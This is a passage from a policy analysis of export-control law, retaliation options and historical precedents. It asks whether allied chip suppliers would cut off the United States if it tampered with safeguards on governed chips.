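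The United States still has a strong case for reshoring, because an earthquake or a Chinese blockade could stop Taiwanese supply even if it had done nothing wrong. An American government is unlikely to stay dependent on foreign suppliers so that they can punish it. Suppliers that want to keep their leverage would have to retain the newest processes or the layers of the supply chain that are hardest to copy. They cannot be sure which layers those will be. Chatham House considers it an open question which companies will hold positions like those of TSMC and ASML in the 2030s.

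For the next two or three years, a broad refusal by Taiwan or South Korea to supply chips could still do severe damage within twelve months. By the early 2030s, if the American plants open as planned and acquire their own packaging and memory, more of the threat would come from the Netherlands and Japan. They could still stop the United States from expanding production or, by withholding materials and servicing, gradually shut down the new factories. But the shortage would begin later than one caused by a Taiwanese refusal, so a state that needed only a brief secret advantage would have less reason to fear it.

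## What suppliers could withhold, and what Washington could withhold in return

A supply cut would begin with a government ordering its own companies not to ship, under export-control laws written mainly to keep weapons technology away from hostile states and terrorists. Supplier governments could use these laws against the United States, but some of the most damaging measures are also the hardest to order legally.

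### What Dutch law allows

Dutch export controls are based on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which covers dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Exporters need a licence for anything on a common EU list, including EUV machines. The list largely follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, changing that agreement requires every member's consent, including Russia's.

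ASML can probably send an EUV machine to Arizona without applying for a new licence. A standing EU licence called EU001 covers most listed goods going to eight trusted destinations, including the United States, according to Ireland's Department of Enterprise. The European Commission, not the Dutch government, would have to remove the United States from EU001. In an emergency, the Commission's decision would take effect immediately and stand unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objected. After the removal, the Dutch government could refuse ASML individual licences.

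The Dutch have more freedom to restrict exports of older machines. Article 9 of the regulation allows a member state to ban or license dual-use goods that are not on the EU list, for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to control ASML's more advanced DUV machines. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Dutch rule requires a licence for every destination outside the EU, and the trade minister makes the final decision. The government can also extend the rule quickly. It announced an extension on 6 September 2024, and the new controls took effect the next day, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact* (2024).

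Taiwan is not one of EU001's eight destinations, so an EUV machine bound for TSMC's main factories normally needs a Dutch licence, which the authorities may suspend or revoke. The Dutch government could therefore stop machines for Taiwan sooner than machines for Arizona. Stopping Taiwan's machines would eventually hurt American chip designers more than stopping Arizona's, but it would also punish Taiwan, a bystander.

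Withdrawing servicing is the only Dutch measure that could do damage within months, but EU law gives the Dutch government little power to order it. The EU's export-control regulation restricts technical assistance mainly when it supports weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and it exempts assistance provided in the United States. The government could perhaps block exports of some spare parts, which count as goods, but ASML's engineers in Arizona could keep working. To withdraw them, the government would probably need a new law, EU sanctions or ASML's cooperation.

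Tampering might satisfy the public-security test in some cases. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) justified the 2024 controls by saying that such machines affect Dutch security because they help to make chips with advanced military uses. That reasoning would apply to any country, so if the United States had disabled the safeguards on its own chips to do forbidden military work, The Hague could argue that new machines would help it do more. The argument is weaker for a flaw planted in exported chips, because withholding a lithography machine does not make those chips safer. Licensing decisions on EUV machines can rest on broader grounds, including foreign policy and international commitments, and a treaty breach would fit those grounds better.

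A government could also act without announcing a punishment. CSIS points out that the Dutch might never publish some changes in how they review licence applications, such as a decision to refuse one type of application by default. Quietly slowing licensing would be a smaller penalty than a ban, but it would be easier to start and reverse.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

The three Asian suppliers have broader laws, and none of them needs permission from a body like the European Commission.

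| Supplier | Main law | Ground that best fits tampering | Who decides, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | International peace and security | The government, by order: days in 2019, about four months in 2023 |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | A trading partner's disregard for South Korea's treaty rights | The trade minister |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | National security | The cabinet, with the legislature's approval within a month |

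South Korea's law is best suited to a case in which an agreement was broken, provided that South Korea was a party to the agreement. Taiwan could easily call a hidden weakness in its ministries' chips a threat to national security, but it would find it harder to make that claim if the United States had tampered only with its own chips.

In July 2019 Japan used its export control law against a friendly neighbour, requiring individual licences for hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* cites a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. None of the four suppliers has a real equivalent of the American rules that still apply to technology once it is abroad, so a company with a factory in the United States might keep supplying customers from there.

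Advance notice would also weaken a supply cut. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023 but did not start enforcing them until July and September. CSIS reports that China imported $5 billion of such equipment in June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and that most of it came from those two countries. American companies would probably stockpile too if they saw a cut coming.

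### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Netherlands could also ask the EU to act as a bloc. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU retaliate against economic pressure from outside, though the EU had not used it as of January 2026, according to Sidley's *The EU’s “Trade Bazooka”* (2026).

The Commission first examines the case, normally for no more than four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm this. At least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, have to agree, normally within ten weeks. The Commission then gives the other country a chance to negotiate. If talks fail, the Commission normally has six months from the Council's decision to propose countermeasures, which need the same majority. They normally take effect within three months of being adopted.

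Those periods add up to about fifteen months. WilmerHale's *The EU Anti-Coercion Regulation* (2024) reports that Bernd Lange, who steered the law through the European Parliament, expected the EU to take only about six months from starting an investigation to imposing measures. On either timeline, a state seeking a brief secret lead might have it before the EU acted.

The EU's possible measures include tariffs, export restrictions, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on financial services or patent protection. The EU could therefore target American software and finance companies without restricting ASML's sales, which would spread the cost beyond the Netherlands.

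Tampering by itself would probably not trigger the instrument. The European Union defines economic coercion as a foreign state using or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment to make the EU or a member state do something or stop doing it. A state that secretly disables safeguards makes no such demand. The definition would apply if the United States threatened to switch off European chips unless the Dutch government changed a policy.

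The instrument would also apply to American retaliation. If the Dutch stopped shipments and Washington imposed tariffs to make them resume, that would be a trade measure aimed at changing a member state's decision. The instrument is therefore more useful for protecting a supplier that has stopped shipments than for punishing the original tampering. The two sides' laws may clash even without tampering. Hlaváček (2026), in *Europe and US Need a Plan for Economic Friendly Fire*, warns that new American sanctions legislation is heading for conflict with these rules.

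Even then, the countermeasures must not exceed the injury to the EU. This limit is sensible in a trade dispute, but it works poorly for deterrence. If the United States gained 10 from tampering and the injury to the EU was 4, a penalty limited to 4 could not deter the tampering, even if punishment were certain.

Voting is another obstacle, because outside pressure usually hurts only a few EU members. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* counted 27 publicly documented cases of economic coercion against EU states since 2016. The broadest case directly affected seven states, fewer than half of the 15 needed for a majority. GTPO proposes letting the Commission formally decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control over retaliation. France and Germany want a new rapid-response measure, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning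 point in EU trade defense* (2026).

### How the foreign direct product rule works

Washington's main legal advantage is the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology even if they never enter the United States.

Its use against Huawei is the clearest case. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on a list of companies that American suppliers could not serve without a licence. TSMC kept making Huawei's chips, because they were Taiwanese products and the existing rules did not cover them. In May 2020 the department extended the rule to chips that Huawei had designed and a foreign factory had made with American software or equipment. TSMC used both, so it stopped taking new orders from Huawei, then its second-largest customer, and ended shipments in September when a 120-day grace period ran out. *Silicon Curtain* (Fischer, 2023) describes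 the rule as reaching any supplier outside the United States that used American-controlled equipment or software.

The department widened the rule again in December 2024. It now covers chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip, and chips made on American machines count as American. CSIS concludes that practically every chip meets that definition. The December rules also restricted South Korean high-bandwidth memory, even when shipped from South Korea. These controls targeted China, so Washington would have to write new ones to use the rule in a dispute over tampering.

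Before September 2024, the United States unilaterally regulated exports of two of ASML's DUV models, according to Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government*. After the Dutch imposed their own licence requirement, ASML (2024) announced that it would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export those machines. The United States gave up control only after the Dutch adopted controls that Washington considered adequate. The MATCH Act, a US bill of 2026, would put similar pressure on allied governments.

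If ASML stopped supplying Arizona, Washington could use the rule to try to stop ASML from supplying anyone else. Washington could not use it to make ASML resume deliveries, because the rule cannot force a company to sell.

### American parts, tools and services

ASML's EUV machines create light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. The laser comes from Trumpf in Germany, but ASML's subsidiary in San Diego develops and builds the light source, where the laser turns the droplets into plasma. Washington could require an export licence for light-source parts and refuse to grant it. ASML could not finish new EUV machines once its stock of those parts ran out, and existing machines would go without some replacement parts.

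CSIS describes American toolmakers as the only or dominant suppliers of several types of chipmaking machine. When the United States restricted sales to China in 2022, it identified eleven types of advanced equipment that had no foreign substitute. It also barred American citizens and companies from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. A similar order against TSMC would deprive it of American machines, maintenance and expertise.

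CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace this American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Replacing it in Taiwan's newest plants would probably take longer, because the estimate concerned Chinese factories well behind TSMC. The estimate still suggests that American control over toolmaking would be much weaker against several suppliers acting together than against one.

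American companies, led by Synopsys and Cadence, also supply most of the software that engineers use to design and check chips. Without it, companies such as Taiwan's MediaTek would struggle to develop new products. Factories could keep making chips from finished designs, so a software ban would do more damage the longer it lasted.

Some American measures would have little to do with chipmaking. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that if allies made even a modest effort to build their own AI capacity, Washington might respond with licence conditions on AI chips, tighter cloud contract terms, pressure through security relationships, or tariffs on semiconductors and equipment. It notes that Noetra, a Japanese AI initiative, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. Washington could also restrict access to frontier AI models, as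 it did briefly in June 2026, or use financial sanctions to cut a company off from banks that need dollars.

Military support is the largest thing Washington could withhold. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, and Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States and host American forces. Taiwan has no such treaty, but it depends on American weapons and on the possibility that American forces would help it resist China.

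### An exchange with the Netherlands

In one scenario, the Dutch government has proof of tampering and persuades the European Commission to remove the United States from EU001. It then stops shipments of machines and parts to American factories and revokes the licences for machines bound for TSMC. Washington responds by withholding parts made in San Diego, raising tariffs on Dutch goods and limiting Dutch access to American AI models.

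After one month, the Netherlands has suffered more than the United States. American companies still receive almost as many chips as before, because the factories that serve them already have their machines. Dutch exporters are paying the tariffs or losing orders, and companies that relied on American AI models have had to find replacements. ASML has lost deliveries to several major customers.

After one year, the damage has spread to both sides. ASML has probably used up its reserve of parts from San Diego, so it cannot complete EUV machines for any customer. TSMC and the South Korean memory makers cannot expand as planned, and some of their existing machines may be out of use for lack of replacement parts.

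After three years, the United States would have about 45% of the computing power it had expected, on the earlier estimate. ASML might have rebuilt the light source in Europe by then, since it owns the subsidiary and many of its engineers understand the design. The United States would still be years from having its own complete EUV machine. But ASML's EUV business would have been disrupted for three years, hurting the Netherlands, and some customers might have learned to manage with less EUV printing.

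Washington could stop ASML from making EUV machines by withholding their light source. The Dutch government has no comparable control over American design software or AI models. But withholding the light source would extend the Dutch ban to factories that the Dutch had not targeted, including those that make chips for Nvidia. Tariffs and restrictions on AI would put pressure on the Netherlands without worsening the shortage of machines.

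### An exchange with Taiwan

Taiwan's cabinet could immediately stop TSMC from delivering AI chips to American customers, then ask the legislature to approve the decision. If it stopped all of TSMC's sales to North America, the company would lose about $12 billion in revenue a month. Washington could respond by suspending arms deliveries, withdrawing American toolmakers' engineers and stopping sales of design software.

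After one month, American data centres are still running, but new AI chips are becoming scarce. Share prices would probably have reacted much sooner. Taiwan has lost revenue, and its government has to consider whether China will see an opportunity in the quarrel. That danger could begin on the first day, before any weapons shortage affected Taiwan's forces.

By the earlier estimate, if other factories can meet 30% of American needs, the United States would have 58% of its expected computing power after one year. TSMC would have lost most of its revenue by then, and its factories may be producing less for all customers because their American machines need parts and maintenance. TSMC's cash might otherwise last about six quarters, but an American ban on servicing would shorten that.

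If alternatives still met 30% of its needs after three years, the United States would have about a third of the computing power it expected. It would probably do somewhat better than that, because it would have moved more designs to Intel and Samsung by then. TSMC might have the money to survive if it stopped investing, but it would have fallen behind on new manufacturing processes and might never recover its American customers. Taiwan would also have gone three years with weaker American protection.

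Each side could stop most of the other's chip business. Nvidia designs chips but would have few advanced ones to sell without TSMC, and TSMC would eventually be unable to run its newest factories without American tools and servicing. A Taiwanese cutoff would do damage sooner, but Washington could also threaten Taiwan's security, which Taiwan could not do to the United States.

### When retaliation would defeat its purpose

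The suppliers' best reply is that American retaliation would destroy the supply it was meant to restore. Brookings argues that mutual dependence gives all sides a reason for restraint, but it also warns allies against using their chokepoints as weapons because this would invite confrontation.

A short calculation shows when the reply works. Let S be the value to the United States of restored supply, q the amount by which a measure raises the chance that the supplier gives way, and B the damage that the measure does to the United States. Retaliation helps to restore supply only if

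**q × S > B**

If, for illustration, a settlement is worth 80 to the United States, a measure that raises the chance of a settlement by 25 percentage points is worth using if the resulting loss to the United States is less than 20. A tariff on Dutch flowers might cause a loss of 2. Withholding the EUV light source might cause a loss of 40, so it would have to raise the chance of a settlement by more than 50 percentage points. Washington might also accept a larger loss to discourage other suppliers from joining in.

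| American measure | Would it damage America's own chip supply? |
|---|---|
| Withholding EUV light-source parts | Yes, by stopping new machines and wearing down existing ones |
| Withdrawing tools and engineers from TSMC | Yes, unless Taiwan has already stopped all deliveries |
| Blocking ASML's or TSMC's sales to other countries | Yes for ASML's sales to TSMC; indirectly for TSMC's own sales |
| Withholding design software | Little at first, but more as joint work with TSMC stops |
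| Tariffs on chips and chipmaking machines | Somewhat, by raising costs for American buyers |
| Tariffs on other goods | Very little |
| Restricting cloud services and AI models | Very little |
| Financial sanctions | Yes if they hit chip companies, little if they do not |
| Reducing military protection | Little for the Netherlands; potentially disastrous for Taiwan |

The reply is therefore strongest against measures aimed at ASML and TSMC. It does little to protect the rest of the Dutch economy, because Washington can pressure farmers, banks and government offices without losing any chips. Even TSMC would have less protection once it had stopped all deliveries to the United States, because by damaging its factories the United States would then lose only the supply it might receive after a settlement.

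Washington would have good reason not to carry out a threat to reduce its military protection of Taiwan. If weaker American support led to a Chinese blockade or invasion, the United States could lose Taiwan's factories for far longer than Taiwan had intended to withhold their chips. Taiwan's government might still be unwilling to test that threat, since it would be risking the island's survival to uphold an agreement about chips.

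The United States could probably outlast the Netherlands for at least the first year, because American factories would still have their machines and Washington could retaliate without worsening its own shortage. Whether it could outlast Taiwan depends on US military support. If both governments kept that support out of the dispute, the United States would suffer severe losses within a year, and Taiwan might hold out that long. If Washington credibly threatened to withdraw it, Taiwan would probably give way first.

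These judgements are uncertain because there seem to be no public estimates of how long ASML could build machines without new parts from San Diego, or how long TSMC could run its newest factories without American servicing. The two companies could work out much of the answer from their own stocks of spare parts, and their governments would need those figures before threatening Washington. Estimates of what the Dutch government would lose without American cloud services would also help.

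## How allies have behaved when Washington spied on them or pressed them

No government has yet had to decide whether to punish tampering with governed chips. The closest evidence comes from six disputes in which the United States spied on its allies, put economic pressure on them or cut off something they used. Allies objected in most of these cases, but there is no public record of any ally cutting off supplies to the United States in response.

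| Dispute | What the United States did | What allies could withhold | What they threatened | What they did | Cost to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, 2013–14 | Spied on allied leaders and citizens, and altered exported routers | Bank data, a trade deal, contracts | To suspend data sharing and block the trade deal | Cancelled a visit and some contracts, expelled an official | Some lost sales, modest limits on spying |
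| Crypto AG, 2020 | Rigged cipher machines sold by a Swiss company | Contracts, intelligence cooperation | Nothing significant in public | Swiss inquiries | Close to none |
| Chip controls, 2022–24 | Pressed allies to restrict sales to China | Lithography machines, materials | Nothing in public | Adopted controls of their own | None from allies |
| Greenland, January 2026 | Threatened tariffs on eight European countries | Access to the EU market | Tariffs and wider trade retaliation | Paused approval of a trade deal | A brief fall in share prices |
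| AI models, June 2026 | Ordered Anthropic to restrict two models | Machines, memory, materials | Nothing in public | No known countermeasure | No known penalty |
| MATCH Act, 2026 | Considered a law to force allied controls on China | Machines and servicing | Possible EU retaliation | Lobbied Congress and the White House | None by early December |

### Surveillance and intercepted routers

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied from its systems. The documents described the mass collection of foreign communications, some of it through American technology companies. In October, the German government said it had information that American intelligence might be monitoring Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone.

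In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA report describing the closest precedent for a compromised chip. According to the report, the agency intercepted routers and servers on their way to foreign buyers, installed surveillance implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. The evidence was unusually strong because it came from the agency's own files. A photograph showed staff opening a box marked Cisco. Cisco denied helping, and its chief executive complained to President Obama that such operations would undermine confidence in the American industry.

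Europe could retaliate through SWIFT, a hub whose payment records the US Treasury accessed under a 2010 agreement. After reports that the NSA had bypassed the agreement, the European Parliament voted 280 to 254 in October 2013 to ask for its suspension. The vote did not bind the European Commission, which said a month later that it had found no breach and kept the agreement in force. In March 2014 the Parliament also warned that it might reject the trade deal then under negotiation with the United States, but the talks continued.

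National governments took smaller steps. President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil called off a state visit to Washington. Her government then chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a contract worth about $4.5 billion. Brazilian officials told Reuters that the spying had counted against Boeing, though the Swedish jets were also cheaper. Germany ended a government contract with the American telecoms company Verizon and told the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave. Obama announced in January 2014 that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security reason, and he extended some privacy protections to foreigners.

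The EU's Court of Justice did more in response to American spying than any of these governments. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, cited Snowden's disclosures in a challenge to Facebook's transfers of European data to the United States. In October 2015, the court struck down the Safe Harbour arrangement, which more than 4,000 American companies used for such transfers. Congress gave Europeans a limited right to sue over misuse of their data, and a replacement arrangement followed in 2016. In the meantime, companies continued most transfers under other legal terms. The judges only had to decide whether the arrangement was lawful, while a government would have had to consider how Washington might retaliate.

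### The customers who were expected to leave

Forecasters expected foreign customers to impose a much larger penalty. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted in August 2013 that American cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. Forrester, a market research company, estimated that the loss to the wider industry might reach $180 billion. In a survey of 1,000 technology managers that the Japanese company NTT published in 2014, almost nine in ten said the disclosures were changing how they bought cloud services. NTT sold competing services, so it had an interest in that answer.

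Customers' actual response was much less dramatic. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016, and in 2015 Forrester cut its estimate of the industry's losses to $47 billion. According to Synergy Research, another market research company, European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. This suggests that Europeans were not gradually leaving American providers either.

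Cisco did suffer at first. In late 2013 it reported that orders had fallen by 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia, and it blamed the disclosures for part of the decline in China. Its annual revenue fell by about 3%, to $47.1 billion, then rose to $49.2 billion the following year. China's government, which had no alliance with Washington to protect, went further than private buyers. Reuters found that its main list for central government purchases included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014.

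These figures are inexact measures of the loss, because Cisco's orders were weak for other reasons too and Amazon might have grown even faster without the disclosures. But they suggest that E, the loss from damaged trust, is small when customers have no equally good alternative. Even the think tank's higher forecast was about $12 billion a year, less than a quarter of the $52.6 billion that the United States budgeted for national intelligence in 2013. Companies also bore this loss, rather than the government that received the intelligence.

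### Crypto AG

The United States had tampered with exported security equipment for far longer than Snowden's documents revealed. In February 2020, *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. The two agencies rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, but the CIA kept its stake until 2018.

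More than 120 countries bought the company's equipment over the decades, including Italy, Spain, Turkey, Japan and South Korea. Japan and South Korea could have used their positions in the chip supply chain to protest, but there is no public sign that either did. The operation had ended by then, and many of the machines were obsolete, so neither had an urgent reason to act.

Switzerland's response mainly hurt an uninvolved company, the Swedish-owned firm that had bought Crypto AG's international business. Switzerland held up the firm's export licences, and the firm then laid off most of its Swiss staff. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known about the rigged machines since 1993 and had later benefited from them. Germany had helped to run the operation. This history complicates the assumption that an allied supplier state would want to expose tampering, because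 it might prefer to keep quiet if its own intelligence service shared in the results.

Customers had received an earlier warning in 1995, when *The Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged Crypto AG's machines. Several countries, including Italy and Argentina, cancelled or suspended contracts, according to the CIA history on which the 2020 reports relied. Iran, which had more reason than most to fear American spying, soon resumed buying. The company kept selling rigged machines for more than two decades after the story.

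### Dutch and Japanese controls on sales to China

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said her country would not copy the American measures one for one. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government publicly threatened to withhold anything from American customers.

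The Netherlands and Japan both introduced export controls in 2023, and Japan's covered 23 types of equipment. Dutch licences still allowed some deliveries of DUV machines until the end of the year, but on 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked one of those licences. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked for some of the shipments to stop.

Washington could change its allies' policy, as Dylan's interviews also suggest. The episode is weaker evidence about whether they would punish an American violation, because the Dutch and Japanese governments had their own worries about Chinese military technology and the United States had not broken a promise to them.

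Compliance also cost ASML little at first. Chinese factories stocked up while they still could, and China's share of ASML's sales roughly doubled in 2023. The Dutch government could therefore satisfy Washington while its most valuable company had record sales. ASML would not have such sales during a supply cut against American customers.

### Tariff threats over Greenland

On 17 January 2026, President Trump threatened a 10% tariff on goods from eight European countries, including the Netherlands, unless the United States could buy Greenland from Denmark. The tariff would begin on 1 February and rise to 25% in June. The threat attacked an ally's interests much more directly than the pressure over chips did, because it concerned territory.

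The EU had a list of tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, which it had prepared in 2025 and then suspended. French President Emmanuel Macron called on the EU to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument. The European Parliament paused its approval of a trade deal with the United States.

Trump withdrew the threat on 21 January after meeting NATO's secretary general in Davos. The EU had not imposed the tariffs or activated the instrument. American share prices had fallen by about 2% the day before but recovered most of the loss within two days.

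The European threats may have contributed to the reversal without being carried out, but investors' alarm, opposition in Congress and the talks with NATO may have mattered as much. The episode shows that European governments will discuss serious retaliation against their main protector when they think a vital interest is at stake. But they discussed trade in general, and the official list of measures did not depend on ASML. Tariffs would also have spread the cost of a dispute across the EU, whereas a ban on chipmaking machines would have concentrated it on one company and its suppliers.

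### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Anthropic responded to the Commerce Department's order of 13 June 2026 by suspending the two models concerned for all users, including customers in both the United States and allied countries. Ninety minutes' notice was far too short for an allied government to bargain over the decision, let alone complete the EU's procedure for retaliation.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could have threatened to slow chip supplies until access returned, but there is no public record that any of them did. The same month, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains.

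The restriction was brief, so governments had little time to organise a response and even less reason to. A long suspension would have been a better test. Still, one of the most important chokepoint states deepened its cooperation after allied governments had just seen how quickly Washington could cut them off.

### The MATCH Act

By then the Dutch government was also opposing the MATCH Act, a bill that members of both parties in Congress had introduced in April 2026. The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to use the foreign direct product rule to impose American controls on their companies' equipment (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill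 Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*).

Existing American restrictions on several Chinese chipmakers let officials judge each subsidiary and licence application separately. The original bill would have removed much of that discretion. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes a presumption that officials would refuse licences for all the named companies' factories and affiliates, including licences for spare parts and technical support.

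The sponsors defend the bill on grounds of fairness as well as security. In a statement published by Senator Kim's office, Senator Pete Ricketts argued that American equipment makers face stricter controls than their allied competitors, which "puts American companies last". ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, responded to the security argument in October that limits on sales would only push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster.

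The limits on servicing could do the most damage. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in customers' factories to maintain and calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts think China's advanced tools could all stop working within a year without that help. American factories depend on ASML's engineers too, so the estimate gives some idea of what might happen in Arizona if the Dutch withdrew servicing.

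The bill could therefore have the unintended effect of pushing the Dutch government to acquire one of the few measures it could use to hurt American chipmaking within months. The government currently has little legal power to order ASML's engineers to stop servicing machines. It might have to create that power to match the American rules, and a future government could try to extend it to other countries, including the United States.

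#### What ASML stands to lose

China provided about 30% of ASML's €32.7 billion in net sales in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive, or nearly €10 billion. ASML expected that share to fall to around 20% in 2026, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (2026). If ASML kept selling at the rate of its record third quarter, when sales reached €11.7 billion, a 20% share would still be worth more than €9 billion a year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

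Investors expected a smaller effect by the end of the decade. JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% in early December (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). ASML could survive that loss, since demand for AI chips had helped raise its quarterly profit to €5 billion.

Retaliation against American customers would add to the damage. The United States accounted for about a sixth of ASML's sales in 2024. If ASML lost those sales as well, it would lose more than a third of its total sales on these figures, even without counting sales to TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A Dutch government trying to protect ASML's revenue would therefore have little reason to retaliate this way.

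#### The Dutch refusal and EU support

Dutch ministers lobbied for months before their public refusal in November. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described a visit to Washington in June as the cabinet's second in a short time. The government joined Pax Silica partly because, Darroch reports, it hoped membership would convince Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and did not need more restrictions.

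Congress did not drop the bill. A scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China then increased support for tighter controls, and congressional negotiators considered attaching the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 18 November the Dutch foreign ministry called controls that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners".

The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was blunter in parliament on 26 November. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). If Congress passed the act, he would ask the US administration not to enforce it. He refused to adopt the controls voluntarily but threatened no penalty if Washington imposed them anyway. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports that his main priority was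 to have the bill taken out of the defence legislation.

Almost all the Dutch parties present backed a motion that day asking Congress to reject the bill in its existing form, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). The parliament's trade committee then wrote directly to Congress, which was an unusual step. In the letter, quoted in Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026), the committee wrote that transatlantic interdependence is nowhere more evident than in semiconductors and warned that the bill would replace partnership with coercion. The committee used mutual dependence as a reason for Washington to cooperate and did not threaten to exploit it.

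The Netherlands also gained support from Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden at a meeting of EU trade ministers in Brussels on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Germany has its own stake in the dispute because Zeiss and Trumpf are based there.

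The Netherlands' five supporters are useful for lobbying, but together the six countries fall nine short of the 15 needed to approve action under the Anti-Coercion Instrument. France's trade minister said he was worried but would wait to see what Congress decided. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) described preparations for a possible trade confrontation.

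In their published statements, Dutch ministers, the Dutch parliament and the Commission did not propose withholding machines from American customers, though officials may have discussed it privately. The public proposals for using chip chokepoints against the United States came from writers such as Dada and the researchers at Forethought.

#### The state of the bill in December

The bill had not become law by 8 December 2026, when Sjoerdsma was about to begin two days of talks in Washington. Congress was due to vote later that month, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Gallego still expected Congress to support further limits on China's access to chip technology.

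If Congress does narrow or delay the bill, it will be hard to tell how much the Dutch contributed, because the bill has also met significant opposition from the American technology industry, according to an article posted in July by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) says that even if the bill passes, the White House may choose not to enforce its toughest provisions, partly to preserve Trump's relations with China's leader, Xi Jinping. ASML would still be exposed to a change of policy or a more hawkish president, he adds. He also warns that forcing Europe to follow American policy could strengthen anti-American politicians there.

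### What an absence of punishment can show

Six disputes without a supply cut are good evidence against the view that allies would readily impose one. They are much less informative about whether the probability is high enough to deter tampering. Suppose that the chance of at least one ally cutting supplies was *a* in every dispute, and that the disputes were independent. The chance of seeing no supply cut in *n* disputes is

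**(1 − a)ⁿ**

If a were 20%, the threshold in the original example, six disputes would pass without a supply cut about 26% of the time. If a were 40%, that would happen about 5% of the time. The record therefore makes a value of 40% or more look unlikely, but it cannot rule out a value slightly above 20%.

Even this calculation counts all six disputes as fair tests, and three of them are not. In 2022–24 the allies partly agreed with Washington's aims, the suspension of Anthropic's models was brief, and the Crypto AG operation was over before most people knew of it. If *a* is 20%, the other three disputes would all pass without a supply cut about half the time.

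The lack of threats is stronger evidence against the optimists than the lack of supply cuts. A government close to withholding machines would probably threaten to do so first, since a threat would do it much less harm than carrying it out and might be enough. The Dutch had an obvious opportunity in November 2026, when ASML's sales were at stake and nearly every party in parliament opposed the bill, but they lobbied instead. They may have given warnings privately, but American officials showed little fear of Dutch retaliation in the earlier dispute.

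The six cases are also biased in the other direction, since they would omit any action that Washington avoided for fear of allied retaliation. The Biden administration held back from using the foreign direct product rule against its allies, mainly to protect the alliances, and Trump dropped the Greenland tariffs before they began. Neither decision proves that a supply cut was a credible threat.

### Spying, commercial harm and a broken agreement

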